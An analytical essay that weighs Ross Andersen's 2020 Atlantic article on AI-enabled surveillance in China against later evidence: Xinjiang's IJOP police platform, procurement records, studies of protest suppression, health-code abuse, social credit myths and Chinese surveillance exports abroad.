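# Ross Andersen's "The Panopticon Is Already Here" (The Atlantic, 2020) and the dispute over AI surveillance in China

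## What Andersen reported and what he argued

In *The Panopticon Is Already Here* (*The Atlantic*, 2020), Ross Andersen argued that Xi Jinping's government was using artificial intelligence (AI) to build an all-seeing system of social control in China. By his account, the government was testing the system on the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim Turkic people in the Xinjiang region, and Chinese companies were selling its components to other governments. An undemocratic government's use of AI to watch, predict and control its population is often called AI-enabled authoritarianism. The article raised questions that are still disputed: whether China has such a system, whether exports of it keep autocrats in power, and whether democracies should therefore race China in AI.

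Andersen was then a deputy editor of the magazine, according to Slashdot's *Will China's AI Surveillance State Go Global?* The article was online by 29 July 2020, the date of a tweet quoting it that Democracy Digest reproduced. It ran in the September issue as a feature, but not as the cover story. CJR's *The Atlantic's Ed Yong tells the whole story of America's pandemic* (2020) describes a plain white cover with the titles of two other pieces, Ed Yong's on the pandemic and Ibram X. Kendi's on racial injustice.

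The title refers to a prison design by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. In 1786 he visited his brother Samuel, an engineer who oversaw labourers on a Russian estate. Samuel had invented a circular building from which a few overseers could watch many workers, as The American Scholar's *Our Post-Privacy World* recounts, and Jeremy adapted it into a prison. Inmates could not tell when the guard was looking, so they would police themselves and the prison would need fewer staff, as Coastal Carolina University's *The Panopticon* explains. Andersen relies on the same logic when he supposes that a surveillance state would welcome false alarms, because citizens who know that innocent behaviour can mark them as threats will start to watch themselves.

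The article came out at a tense moment. By Andersen's figure, more than a million Uyghurs had disappeared into camps after a crackdown that Xi ordered in 2014. Beijing had responded to the huge 2019 marches in Hong Kong with a national-security law. The Trump administration had cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American microchips in 2018 and was making it harder for Chinese students to enter the United States. During the pandemic, an algorithm gave Chinese citizens a green, yellow or red code that determined whether they could board a train or enter a building. Peterson (2020) argued in *Designing Alternatives to China's Repressive Surveillance State* that the pandemic gave China a chance to soften the reputation of its surveillance technology.

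### Where the material came from

Andersen's own observations come from one trip to Beijing in the summer of 2019. He carried a burner phone and a computer wiped of data. He spent a morning at the Institute of Automation, a state laboratory under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where cameras watched the lobby and posters of Mao Zedong, Deng Xiaoping and Xi hung on the walls. He interviewed the computer scientist Yi Zeng there and saw his laboratories. When he bought a coffee with a chip card in a fashionable district, people glared, since nearly everyone paid by phone. To enter Tiananmen Square, he had to have his passport and face scanned. Inside, he saw police jogging in file with body-size shields, and no protesters. He reports no visit to Xinjiang. A face scan at one politically sensitive square would be expected whether China had a national system or only a good local one.

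Michael Kratsios, the US government's chief technology officer, told Andersen that China used "predatory lending" to sell cheap telecoms equipment to developing countries, which put it in a position to control their networks and data. He also said that democracies had to lead in technology if they wanted Western values built into it. Kratsios was promoting a government policy, and Andersen quotes no response from Chinese officials or the governments that bought the equipment.

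Andersen took most of the article's material on Xinjiang, and nearly all of its material on exports, from other people's reporting, usually without naming them, as magazine writers do. He credits the anthropologist Darren Byler with the detail that some Uyghurs hid their phones' data cards by freezing them into dumplings. He writes that police made Uyghurs install "nanny apps" that searched chat logs for Quran verses and images for Arabic script. He also describes checkpoints every few blocks, where software matched faces against photographs from compulsory "health checks" at which police also took blood, DNA and voice recordings. He describes a police database that recorded whether residents had begun to leave home by the back door or were talking less to their neighbours. That description fits the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), the police system in Xinjiang that combines data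 on residents and flags some for investigation, though Andersen never uses the name. His list of foreign buyers of Chinese surveillance technology includes Mongolia and Ecuador.

Some of Andersen's technical evidence is company advertising, and he marks it as such. The firm Hanwang "claims" to recognise people in masks 95 per cent of the time. CETC, the state-owned company that built much of Xinjiang's surveillance system, "boasts" of pilot projects in other provinces that lay "a robust foundation for a nationwide rollout". Such claims are better evidence of what the police want to buy than of what works. His better evidence comes from 2018, when an unnamed security activist broke into a facial-recognition system, apparently connected to the government, that could pick out Uyghurs by their features and also logged the serial numbers of passing phones. Alibaba hosted the system, which contained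 a reference to City Brain, Alibaba's software platform for combining a city's sensor and camera data. This is the article's most concrete example of data integration, which means joining separate records into one profile per person.

The rest is conjecture. Sensors on self-driving cars could feed a 3-D model of each city that is updated every second and shows where every inhabitant is. Microphones in smart mattresses could add sound. City Brain or its successors "may even be able to read unspoken thoughts" through brain–computer interfaces, so even a suppressed reaction to a clip of Xi could be recorded. Smart locks could hold a suspect until the police arrived. Andersen is honest that this is speculation, using *could* and *may*, but a quick reader will miss the change because he often puts real and imagined surveillance in the same sentence. In one sentence, City Brain "could absorb" footage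 from street cameras as well as from 1.9 million facial-recognition cameras that a Chinese telecoms firm was actually installing.

### The argument in steps

Andersen makes his case by narrative and never lists his premises. Put as strongly as his material allows, they are these:

1. AI removes the need for masses of human informers. Mao divided cities into grids where local spies kept "sharp eyes" out for disloyalty, and the officers of East Germany's Stasi grew tired on late shifts. Software can watch every feed without tiring. Xi's government reused Mao's phrase for Sharp Eyes, its programme to cover key public spaces with video surveillance.
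2. Separate data can be joined. Telecoms firms must scan the face of anyone who signs up for a mobile phone, which ties that phone's searches, payments and movements to a face. From there the state can reach the owner's identity number, police file, tax returns and medical records.
3. Joined data can predict dissent. What Andersen calls "precog algorithms" would keep a running score of the threat each person posed to the party. This is predictive policing (software that flags people or places before anything has happened) turned on politics.
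4. Xinjiang is the trial. Once the system works there, no technical limit will stop Xi from extending it across the country.
5. The system can be sold. Autocrats usually fall to coups or mass protests, and both need people to organise. Under pervasive surveillance they may never manage to.
6. No court, newspaper or election in China can restrain it. Private firms have a legal duty to assist the intelligence services, and no independent press exists to expose secret demands for data.
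7. Only China's citizens can stop it.

The ambition in the first two steps was official policy. In 2015 the Ministry of Public Security called for a national video network that would be "omnipresent, completely connected, always on and fully controllable", according to Stanford Rewired's *Data-Driven Diplomacy*. The sixth step describes institutions as they stood at the time, so it doesn't depend on a forecast.

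The third step has the least support. Andersen gives no case in which software identified a political opponent before that person had done anything. His best defence is his point about false alarms. If the purpose is to frighten people into obedience, the predictions need not be accurate, so the crudeness of the software is a weaker objection than it seems.

Andersen's account of Xinjiang also fits poorly with the first step of his argument, that the technology was perfected there. He reports that the government moved thousands of Han Chinese "big brothers and sisters" into Uyghur homes to watch the families, and that police at checkpoints scrolled through phones by hand. The surveillance he describes still relied heavily on people. Machines might replace them later, but the trial had not shown that.

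Andersen's article makes a more careful claim than its title. He wrote that systems of the scope he described were "still in development" and that most personal data in China had not yet been combined, even within single companies. The government had no single repository, partly because agencies fought over turf. Even the most complex systems were brittle. City Brain had yet to integrate its surveillance functions fully, and in 2018 a government camera mistook a face on the side of a bus for a jaywalker. He wrote that a "crude version" was already running in Xinjiang, so the title's "already" is defensible there. For the rest of China, the article is a forecast. The forecast depends on his judgement that there were "no hard political barriers" to joining the data, which he gives just after mentioning the turf wars. Rivalry between agencies is a common political barrier, and he does not explain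 why he expects it to be overcome.

### Yi Zeng and the Beijing AI Principles

Andersen writes that he went to Beijing to see Zeng and to look for a sign that China's citizens might resist. (Zeng is the family name, although Andersen calls him Yi.) Zeng was 37 and deputy director of the institute's Research Center for Brain-inspired Intelligence. Andersen singles out two Chinese intellectuals for warning about the misuse of AI, Zeng and the philosopher Zhao Tingyang.

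Zeng's claim to that description was the Beijing AI Principles of May 2019, which Andersen presents as a manifesto that Zeng had published, though they were more of an institutional product. Zeng spoke for them as a director of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019). Digital Watch's *Chinese institutes and companies launch Beijing AI Principles* lists among the endorsers Peking and Tsinghua universities, the Institute of Automation, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, the company behind City Brain. One of the 15 points is that human "privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy, and rights should be sufficiently respected", as given in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. How much protection this offers depends largely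 on how "sufficiently" is interpreted. The document also lacked the force of government policy. According to TechNode's *Beijing AI principles a step in the right direction* (2019), the State Council, China's chief administrative authority, had neither written nor endorsed it, though the science ministry backed BAAI and had very likely approved the text.

When Andersen asked how people had received the Principles, Zeng said that some dismissed them as an "official show" by the Beijing government. "But this is my life's work," he added. He talked freely about abuses, saying he hated the facial recognition software that some Chinese schools had used to track whether pupils were paying attention, and he insisted on the word "hate." He told his students that he hoped none of them would work on killer robots.

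Andersen then asked about power. Zeng replied that the government had invited many technical experts to speak about the risks of AI, some of them to Xi himself, and that it was still learning, like other governments. Andersen asked what mechanism would ensure that the Principles prevailed if they conflicted with the government's interests. "I, personally, am still in a learning phase on that problem," Zeng said. They also discussed a hypothetical country that promotes AI ethics as a cover for selling surveillance systems to autocrats. Zeng said the scenario worried him and did not name China, an omission that is hard to interpret because he was a state employee talking to a foreign journalist.

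The last exchange gives the article its ending. Zeng thought that a machine capable of empathy might exist by 2030. Andersen asked him to imagine that he had built one that surpassed people at everything except empathy, and that the security services broke down his door and demanded the password because they wanted the software for a billion humanoid soldiers. "I would destroy my computer and leave," Zeng said. He would then quit his job and build robots that make art. Andersen seems to have believed him, and later writes that wresting power from the party may take a million such acts of disobedience. But Zeng's answer also conceded Andersen's point about mechanisms, because Zeng could only offer his own refusal, and a government with other engineers can work around that.

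Zeng's standing has grown since. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists him as a member of the United Nations' High-Level Advisory Body on AI, an expert for UNESCO and the World Health Organization, a board member of China's national committee on AI governance, and founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. In a November 2025 lecture and interview, summarised in Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi*, he called the UN the only legitimate body in which all countries have equitable representation. He also argued that data used by AI systems should stay in the country they come from. Such a rule protects people from foreign companies but not from their own government.

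By July 2026 Zeng Yi held a chair at Renmin University in Beijing. That month he told the World Peace Forum that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI, and that the risk of AI replacing humanity and driving it extinct had always existed, according to Guancha's *Zeng Yi: The Risk of AI Replacing Humans and Causing Human Extinction Has Always Existed* (2026). In November he proposed that the government warn companies of safety hazards as a public service and that countries notify one another of serious incidents, Xing (2026) reported in *Wuzhen Voices* for the state news site Guangming Online. The proposal does not address Andersen's question of who restrains the state.

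### The institute's work with the police

Andersen called the Institute of Automation a basic research facility and mentioned briefly that it passed practical inventions on to companies and the army. Its ties to the police were much closer than his visit revealed. In *Eyes Wide Open*, a case study for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, Stoff and Tiffert (2021) examined the institute's Chinese and English websites, its commercial spin-offs and two sets of publication records from 2014 to 2020. Most of the troubling material they found was available only in Chinese.

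The companies are the strongest part of their evidence. At least five firms that grew out of the institute's research, or had close ties to it, sold surveillance products to the police. One of them, Vistek, said its "safe city" products (cameras, networks and police software for city governments) served anti-terrorism work in Xinjiang. Another, Watrix, advertised software that identifies people by gait from up to fifty metres away, with their faces covered. The institute's investment arm also held a stake in Hanwang, the firm whose claim about masks Andersen quoted. In December 2019, a few months after his visit, the institute's iris-recognition team won a Ministry of Public Security award for a handheld police terminal that reads irises, faces and fingerprints. Tan Tieniu, a former director of the institute, had roles in four of the five firms while serving as a deputy director of Beijing's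 liaison office in Hong Kong. The US Treasury sanctioned him.

The publication survey provides weaker evidence. Out of 493 papers in a Chinese database, Stoff and Tiffert identified 19 that in their view clearly support public security and surveillance. Eleven of these had co-authors or funding from the Ministry of Public Security, or appeared in one of its journals. But the 19 include a method for spotting birds' nests on railway power lines and two papers on aligning images of lungs, which qualified because of their co-authors' employers. The study did not assess how well any of the technology performed. Stoff and Tiffert wanted the institute put on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence.

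Stoff and Tiffert were more tentative about the centre where Zeng worked. Many of its staff also belonged to the institute's pattern-recognition laboratory, the hub of the police work, and some of its researchers' papers dealt with tracking objects, estimating body poses and uncrewed aircraft, all of which have surveillance or military uses. Stoff and Tiffert concluded that the centre's research "may advance" the laboratory's contribution to mass surveillance. They did not discuss Zeng himself, but they wrote more firmly that the party-state can demand the research and data of any of the institute's employees, "irrespective of their personal rectitude". Andersen had raised that possibility with Zeng through a story about robot soldiers and a broken door.

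## Does China have the system he described?

People who think Andersen was right see IJOP, the Xinjiang police platform, as the first working version of a national system. Police in other provinces buy the same kinds of equipment under the same national programmes, Beijing has ordered them to connect it, and no court can stop them. Samantha Hoffman, who studies Chinese surveillance at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), accepts that the result is untidy, but she told ChinaFile that these projects run for years or decades and can be effective long before they are perfect.

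ChinaFile, an online magazine published by the Asia Society, also produced the best-documented reply. In *State of Surveillance* (2020), which appeared three months after Andersen's article went online, Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg examined some 76,000 government procurement notices and related documents from 2004 to May 2020. Without naming Andersen, they criticized analysis that "too often mistakes official rhetoric for results". They agreed that Xinjiang had a radically invasive system, but said China's leaders had not built a panopticon that could track anyone, anywhere in the country, at any time. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei goes further, arguing that the party's control still depends mainly on people: millions of informers, many of them unpaid, and police officers who knock on doors. If he is right, political calm in China does not prove that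 the cameras are responsible for it.

### How the Xinjiang platform works

The best evidence about IJOP comes from the app that officers carry. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to take it apart and determine what information it holds and what instructions it gives users. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) reports the results.

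The platform automatically receives data from street cameras, checkpoints, the entry systems of housing compounds and schools, and "wifi sniffers" that record the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. It also uses electricity, petrol station and parcel delivery records. Officials type in much of the rest. From 2014 the Xinjiang authorities sent 200,000 cadres to visit people regularly at home, and the app prompts them to enter details such as a resident's height, blood type and political affiliation. The platform links all of this to one person through their national identity number.

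The platform then flags departures from what its designers considered normal, such as using a phone registered to somebody else, using too much electricity, or leaving one's registered area without police permission. The app also lists 36 "person types" for special attention, including people who have returned from abroad, people who collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm", and people who have stopped using a smartphone. Type 14, people who avoid their neighbours and seldom use the front door, matches the database Andersen described. Officers must also log any use of 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp and Skype.

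A flag can become an "investigative mission", in which the central system sends an officer a message identifying the person and the problem. The officer questions the person or their relatives, sometimes searches the person's phone, and records on a form whether further investigation is needed. Leniency is risky for the officer, because the app scores officers on how they carry out their tasks and, in the same campaign, the authorities detain officials they suspect of disloyalty.

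The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists obtained four leaked secret police bulletins about IJOP from June 2017. The Irish Times' *China Cables* reports that in roughly one week, the platform produced the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons" in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps, formally arrested another 706 and put a further 2,096 under preventative surveillance. About two-thirds of the people on the list were therefore detained almost at once. Officials did check the names, but innocence does not explain all the remaining cases. They could not find some people, and others had died while someone else kept using their identity cards. China's embassy in London called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news". James Mulvenon, an expert in authenticating classified Chinese papers, said they followed the official templates completely.

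A second leak fits the same sequence. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) describes the leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. IJOP had apparently flagged them, and officials then evaluated them and sent them to the camps.

ChinaFile's *'Because There Were Cameras, I Didn't Ask Any Questions'* describes how the system affected Vera Zhou, a University of Washington student who belongs to the Hui, a Chinese Muslim group. She went home to Xinjiang in 2017 and used a virtual private network (VPN), which gets round China's internet blocks, to reach sites such as her university email. Police noticed and held her for months without legal proceedings. After her release she could not leave her neighbourhood without permission. She got through identity checks by holding her head high and pretending that she had forgotten her card, as a rich Han student might, but in the summer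 of 2019 an alarm sounded when she scanned it at a shopping-centre checkpoint. People could therefore get past the checks by acting confidently, at least if they looked Han, but the system still led Zhou to stay at home for a time.

All this took a great deal of work. At the beginning of 2017, Xinjiang's police hired 90,000 assistants, who stopped passers-by, watched the face scanners and fed the results back into the data. Human Rights Watch reports that one official lamented that colleagues' eyes had grown red from keeping up with the work IJOP created. Andersen was right that an integrated system was operating in Xinjiang. Pei's point holds there too, because without the visits, searches and checkpoints, the platform would have had far less data and nobody to act on its lists.

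### How far the data are joined elsewhere

Outside Xinjiang, procurement records show that authorities bought a lot of surveillance equipment but did much less to connect their systems. In 2019 alone, authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of the national total, bought surveillance equipment. Contracts from 2016 to 2020 that mentioned Sharp Eyes were worth more than 14 billion yuan (2.1 billion US dollars). But ChinaFile counted over 8,500 separate state and party agencies among the buyers in about 22,000 awarded contracts, and each put its own system out to tender. No single database held all the country's surveillance data, and even a sophisticated tracking system might lose track of someone who crossed a county line.

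The equipment was often less advanced than the publicity suggested. When Chongxin county in Gansu province sought nearly 400 cameras in 2019, it listed only five as suitable for facial recognition, three for the bus station and two for a temple popular with tourists. The central government had complained in a 2015 policy paper of poor planning and unstandardised sharing. Officials responded, and the number of contracts that mentioned shared video platforms rose every year to 2019. That year, Beijing's city government wanted a platform to pool footage from about 200,000 cameras belonging to different departments, with capacity for a million.

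Procurement notices record what officials wanted and sometimes what they paid for, but provide little evidence of whether it worked. Batke and Ohlberg can show that agencies bought systems separately, but a later software contract or an informal arrangement between two police bureaus could join those systems without leaving much trace in their sample. Their sample also included few notices from Xinjiang, where officials had probably removed some or never posted them.

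By 2025 China had moved closer to the system Andersen described but had not fully achieved it. In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, an article for the *Journal of Democracy*, Weber (2025) puts the number of cameras at 700 million, one for every two citizens. He writes that China has focused on data integration for fifteen years, but that its systems are still "not always interoperable" because cities and provinces bought from different firms. Even within one city, the police often use software that does not work with other services. Information from Tibet, he writes, still passes through layers of bureaucrats on its way to Beijing. But data sharing has spread from cities to groups of provinces. The Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei region, with about 109 million people, was the first to share data across provincial borders, and Jiangsu, Shanghai and Zhejiang, with 174 million, followed. Weber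 concludes that the party can monitor more than a fifth of the population "via a single pair of screens". That seems too strong, because he does not say which records the provinces exchange, and a shared data programme covering 283 million people need not contain a usable police profile of each of them.

An April 2026 hearing of the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, points to the same mixture. Commissioner Leland Miller opened it by saying that Beijing was working to bring its data into a "unified, state-directed framework" (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Taking a Bigger Byte*, 2026). Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, described agencies whose powers overlap and compete. The Cyberspace Administration puts security first, while the National Data Bureau, founded in 2023, wants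 data to circulate. Even within one province, some local branches of the Cyberspace Administration stress surveillance and others the digital economy. Cory also said that no independent court limits what the state may take. The hearing was mainly about commercial data and espionage, so it bears on police databases only indirectly, but it helps to separate two things that Andersen ran together: the state's legal power to obtain almost any record, and its ability to hold those records in one place, in a form that an officer can search. The second is an engineering and bureaucratic problem that China has only partly solved.

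The evidence is mixed on whether Xinjiang is a trial for the rest of the country. Human Rights Watch found that its platform, IJOP, uses the same basic designs that police are planning and building elsewhere. Whether IJOP exchanges data with other provinces is unknown, though one small clue suggests that it did not in 2017. When a person disappeared from the system, the app let officers record that he or she "has left Xinjiang", which a connected platform would presumably have shown already. But according to ChinaFile, the dense checkpoints are found only in Xinjiang, and the small street-corner police stations only in Xinjiang and Tibet. The government has not judged that other populations need such scrutiny, but that political decision could change faster than the infrastructure.

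### Whether the software predicts anything

Mulvenon described IJOP to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists as a machine-learning platform that substitutes AI for human judgement. But after the app was taken apart, Human Rights Watch reported that much of the system appeared to consist of simple conditional rules, such as investigating a driver who is not the car's registered owner. Human Rights Watch never logged in, and the central system remained "largely a black box", so it may have been doing more advanced analysis. On the available evidence, however, the platform needed little that a computer scientist would call AI to put thousands of people in camps within a week. It relied on joined records, broad rules and a government willing to detain people on that basis.

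Police elsewhere wanted more. In 2017 a district police bureau in Harbin, in the north-east, sought software that would learn from old terrorism cases and make predictions "about all people". Two counties in Gansu specified a system that would give everyone it caught on camera a daily score, based on behaviour such as entering an area for the first time or entering and not leaving. ChinaFile found these requests in tender documents, which describe what buyers want rather than what they have, and vendors have good reason to exaggerate what their products can do.

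*"An Invisible Cage"* (Mozur, Xiao and Liu, 2022), a *New York Times* investigation, came closer to documenting actual use. Police in Tianjin had bought software from the camera maker Hikvision that scored petitioners, people who take complaints against officials to higher authorities, on how likely they were to travel to Beijing. In southern China, police refused a woman permission to join her husband in Hong Kong after software flagged their marriage as suspicious because they were seldom in the same place. These cases show software shaping police decisions, but the reporters called the technology largely unproven and had no figures for how often its warnings were correct. The Tianjin system also ranked people the authorities already knew from their complaints, which is a much easier task than finding a dissident among strangers, as Andersen's "precog algorithms" would have to do. One elderly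 petitioner still got to Beijing by turning off his phone, paying cash and buying train tickets to false destinations.

Andersen argued that inaccurate software can still frighten people, and evidence from Xinjiang supports him. The anthropologist Darren Byler told ChinaFile that rumours there "make people think it's better than it really is". Elsewhere the effect is less clear. Bentham's panopticon depended on prisoners knowing they could be watched, but some Chinese tenders specify equipment that can collect information without disturbing daily life, or that officers can operate remotely to hide its use. ChinaFile judged that many citizens do not realise how closely the state can watch them. In a 2019 online survey by a Beijing research centre, about two-thirds of respondents agreed that facial recognition had made public places safer, while 57 per cent worried about their movements being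 tracked. The respondents chose to take part, so the figures are only a rough guide, but they do not show a population paralysed by fear of surveillance.

### Whether it prevents protest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is the most serious attempt to measure the effect of AI surveillance on unrest. It compares 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, with nearly three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. In the quarter after unrest in an area, local governments bought significantly more facial-recognition AI, along with more high-resolution cameras.

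It is harder to show that the purchases reduced unrest, because the places that buy the most are often those that expect trouble. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects how many people protest but is outside local officials' control. Weather that favoured protest led to a smaller increase in unrest in prefectures that had already invested heavily in facial recognition than in those that had not. Companies that won government contracts produced about 49 per cent more software in the following two years, but that figure measures innovation, not the effect on protest.

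The design is clever, and it provides better evidence than police press releases. It supports the claim that facial recognition reduced unrest on average, in the places that bought it, during those years. It doesn't show whether the cameras did this alone or together with the policing that came with them, and a fall in reported protests may be partly due to less reporting. An average over thousands of mostly local disputes is also weak evidence of how facial recognition would affect unrest over a grievance that the whole country shares.

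Covid lockdowns became such a grievance in 2022. On 13 October banners on a Beijing bridge called for freedom, elections and an end to lockdowns. On 24 November a fire in a tower block in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people, and protesters blamed the deaths partly on the lockdown there. Thousands then protested in several cities, many holding blank sheets of paper. The largest crowds gathered in Shanghai, more than three thousand kilometres from the fire. These were probably the biggest anti-government demonstrations since 1989, Weber notes, and the authorities failed to prevent them. Within weeks the government had abandoned its zero-covid policy.

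The technology proved more useful after the protests. *How China's Police Used Phones and Faces to Track Protesters* (Mozur, Fu and Chang Chien, 2022) describes a Beijing man in his twenties who went out in a balaclava and goggles and changed his jacket when he thought plain-clothes officers were following him. The police rang him the next day because his phone had been in the area of the protest. Twenty minutes later three officers were at his door, though he had not told them where he lived. Police also used facial recognition and informers to find participants. This is a serious power, and it may well have deterred a second round of protests. But Andersen had suggested that people under pervasive surveillance might never manage to organise, and these protesters did, with little formal structure and almost no warning.

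It is hard to know how often cameras lead to an arrest. The lawyer Xu Zhiyong hid for nearly two months without using a mobile phone before police caught him in February 2020. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told ChinaFile that finding definitive proof of the technology's role in a case like his was "like trying to find a needle in the sea".

### Health codes and social credit

Andersen warned that the pandemic's health codes could become political, and within two years they did. In April 2022, several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' deposits. In June, depositors who travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money found that their codes had turned red, which meant quarantine, although they were not infected and had no known contact with anyone who was. The city's own disciplinary investigators found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors,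 and the city punished five of those officials.

Officials had a list of the depositors' names and misused a system built for something else. No algorithm had identified the depositors as a threat. The abuse required only that the system exist and that nobody be able to refuse the officials. It caused an outcry in China, including in the state press, which led to the punishments. It also worked only briefly. In July, hundreds of depositors protested in Zhengzhou until unidentified men in plain clothes attacked them.

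He was less accurate about social credit, which he presented as a plan to score every citizen. Specialists have been correcting this idea for years. Brussee (2022) explains in *China's social credit score – untangling myth from reality*, written for the Berlin institute MERICS, that no national score exists. Social credit is a loose collection of records, blacklists and rules, and most of it concerns companies. Its harshest penalties for individuals fall mainly on people who defy court judgments, typically by not paying debts. These people can't buy air or high-speed rail tickets. Some cities tried giving residents points, and Alibaba's financial affiliate ran a voluntary commercial score. Foreign reports often merged the two into one national plan. The daily scores that the Gansu counties wanted from their cameras were unrelated to social credit, but they were much closer to what Andersen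 feared.

### What language models have added

When Andersen wrote, software could match a face or a number plate but could not make much sense of a free-form question or a long file. Large language models have changed that. According to Weber, police can now search hundreds of thousands of cameras for, say, a person in a green hoodie, and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek have made such searches cheap. In March 2025 the computer maker Lenovo introduced a city-management system in which one AI agent coordinates others and can carry out decisions as well as suggest them. Yichang and Wuyishan were the first cities to get it. Weber imagines such a system barring protesters from public transport and assigning them an hour a day with an indoctrination chatbot, a hypothetical scenario much like Andersen's smart mattresses. Weber's evidence for the products themselves comes largely from Chinese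 media reports of their launches. For now humans approve the crucial decisions, and police robots may identify suspicious behaviour but not arrest anyone.

ASPI's *The Party's AI* (December 2025) describes a less spectacular change that may matter more. It traces the use of AI throughout criminal justice, from police surveillance to courts and prisons, and finds that companies now use it for much of the routine work of online censorship. It also describes Chinese efforts to build language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, which would help the authorities follow what minorities say in their own languages. This bears directly on Pei's argument, because the party has needed many people to read messages, summarise reports and decide which of them deserve attention, and for Uyghur and Tibetan it has needed people it does not fully trust.

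## Do Chinese exports entrench autocrats abroad?

China's ruling party relies on informers and police officers as well as cameras, and Chinese companies can export only the equipment. Andersen still expected sales of this equipment to change history more than the railways and cities China was building abroad. He wrote that China was supplying surveillance tools to dozens of "actual and would-be autocracies", and that within a few years they would become complete systems that dictators could "plug and play". He thought opponents might then be unable to organise, and billions of people might never gain political freedom.

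The rival account focuses on why governments buy these systems. They want cameras for crime and traffic as well as for watching opponents. Democracies are also among the buyers, some sellers are firms from democracies, and many systems work less well than buyers hoped. The political scientist Sheena Greitens argued for studying demand in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Brookings Institution, 2020). She counted more than 80 countries that had adopted Chinese surveillance platforms since 2008, and argued that American policy would fail if it ignored the problems local officials were trying to solve. If she is right, a government that wants to spy on its opponents will look for another supplier when it can't buy from China.

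### What became of the deals he listed

Andersen's examples range from working systems to possible sales. Hikvision had an office in Johannesburg. Egypt's planned capital was to run on a "smart city" platform, but the project had not named a vendor. In Singapore, Chinese companies had bid for a contract to put facial-recognition cameras on all 110,000 lampposts.

In 2018 Zimbabwe's government agreed to a surveillance network from CloudWalk, a Guangzhou company. Andersen reported that the terms required Zimbabwe to send images of its inhabitants to China, where CloudWalk would use them to improve its recognition of dark-skinned faces. There is little public evidence that CloudWalk built the network or received the images, so the deal is better evidence of the company's aims than of the government's ability to monitor people.

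Ethiopia is the clearest case of repression. ZTE sold the state a telephone network with built-in access for officials, and interrogators played detainees recordings of their own calls. Human Rights Watch documented the practice in 2014, along with spyware that Ethiopia had bought from European firms. This wiretapping needed no AI, and it did not prevent the mass protests that spread through the Oromia region from late 2015 and continued despite a state of emergency. In February 2018 the prime minister announced his resignation. The ruling coalition stayed in power under a new leader, who released thousands of political prisoners.

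Chinese companies also completed Ecuador's $240 million camera network, which China financed. In 2019 *The New York Times* found that the footage went to the domestic intelligence agency as well as the police, and that one camera stood outside the home of a retired colonel who had criticised President Rafael Correa. It also found that there were far too few officers to watch the network's some 4,300 cameras. Correa's successor broke with him, and in October 2019 protesters forced the new president to restore fuel subsidies.

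In Serbia, Huawei supplied the cameras, but the government struggled to get legal authority for facial recognition. In 2021 and again in 2022, the interior ministry withdrew draft laws that would have allowed it, after digital rights groups campaigned against them. A fatal collapse at a railway station in Novi Sad in November 2024 set off protests that drew hundreds of thousands of people, and the prime minister announced his resignation within three months. The best-documented spying on Serbian activists in this period targeted their phones and did not involve Huawei's cameras. An Amnesty International investigation published in December 2024 found that police had unlocked activists' phones with tools from Cellebrite, an Israeli firm, and planted spyware on some of them.

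*The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Zambia and Uganda spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. Zambia's president lost an election in 2021 and left office, while Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, stayed in power. Ugandan police said they had used the capital's cameras to find people involved in the unrest of November 2020. The outcomes probably differed because Zambia still held elections that a president could lose.

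These histories count against the strongest version of Andersen's claim, that organised opposition could become impossible. They are weaker evidence on whether surveillance makes opposition rarer, because nobody can count the protests it may have deterred.

The benefits that sellers advertise are also uncertain. Jonathan Hillman and Maesea McCalpin examined "safe city" sales for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (2019). Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46 per cent in the Kenyan areas its system covered in 2015. Kenyan police figures showed a much smaller fall in Nairobi that year and, by 2017, more reported crime than before the cameras were installed. These figures suggest that buyers often get less than sellers promise, though they don't measure the system's political uses.

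### Counting the buyers

When Andersen wrote, the standard count came from Steven Feldstein, a fellow at an American think tank. He reported in an April 2019 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2019) that Chinese companies were exporting AI surveillance technology to at least 54 of the 90 countries he had studied. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019) extended the search that September and found at least 75 countries using AI for surveillance, with Chinese firms supplying 63 and Huawei alone supplying 50, according to Biometric Update's *Carnegie report says facial recognition and AI surveillance spreading faster than thought*. The largest non-Chinese supplier was Japan's NEC, with 14 countries, according to Fierce Electronics' *Report says AI is helping countries watch its citizens more*.

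The index supports Andersen's statement that China led the market, but it does not show that the buyers were autocrats. The United States and France were among the users, and Feldstein said the number of democracies among them surprised him. WRAL TechWire reported that the index also did not distinguish between legitimate public safety uses and spying on opponents.

Some of its entries were also doubtful. IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, objected in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* that Feldstein had mixed ordinary cameras with AI cameras and had misjudged which companies mattered in which countries. He revised parts of the work in response. But IPVM also argued that the index understated how much more AI surveillance China uses than Western democracies do.

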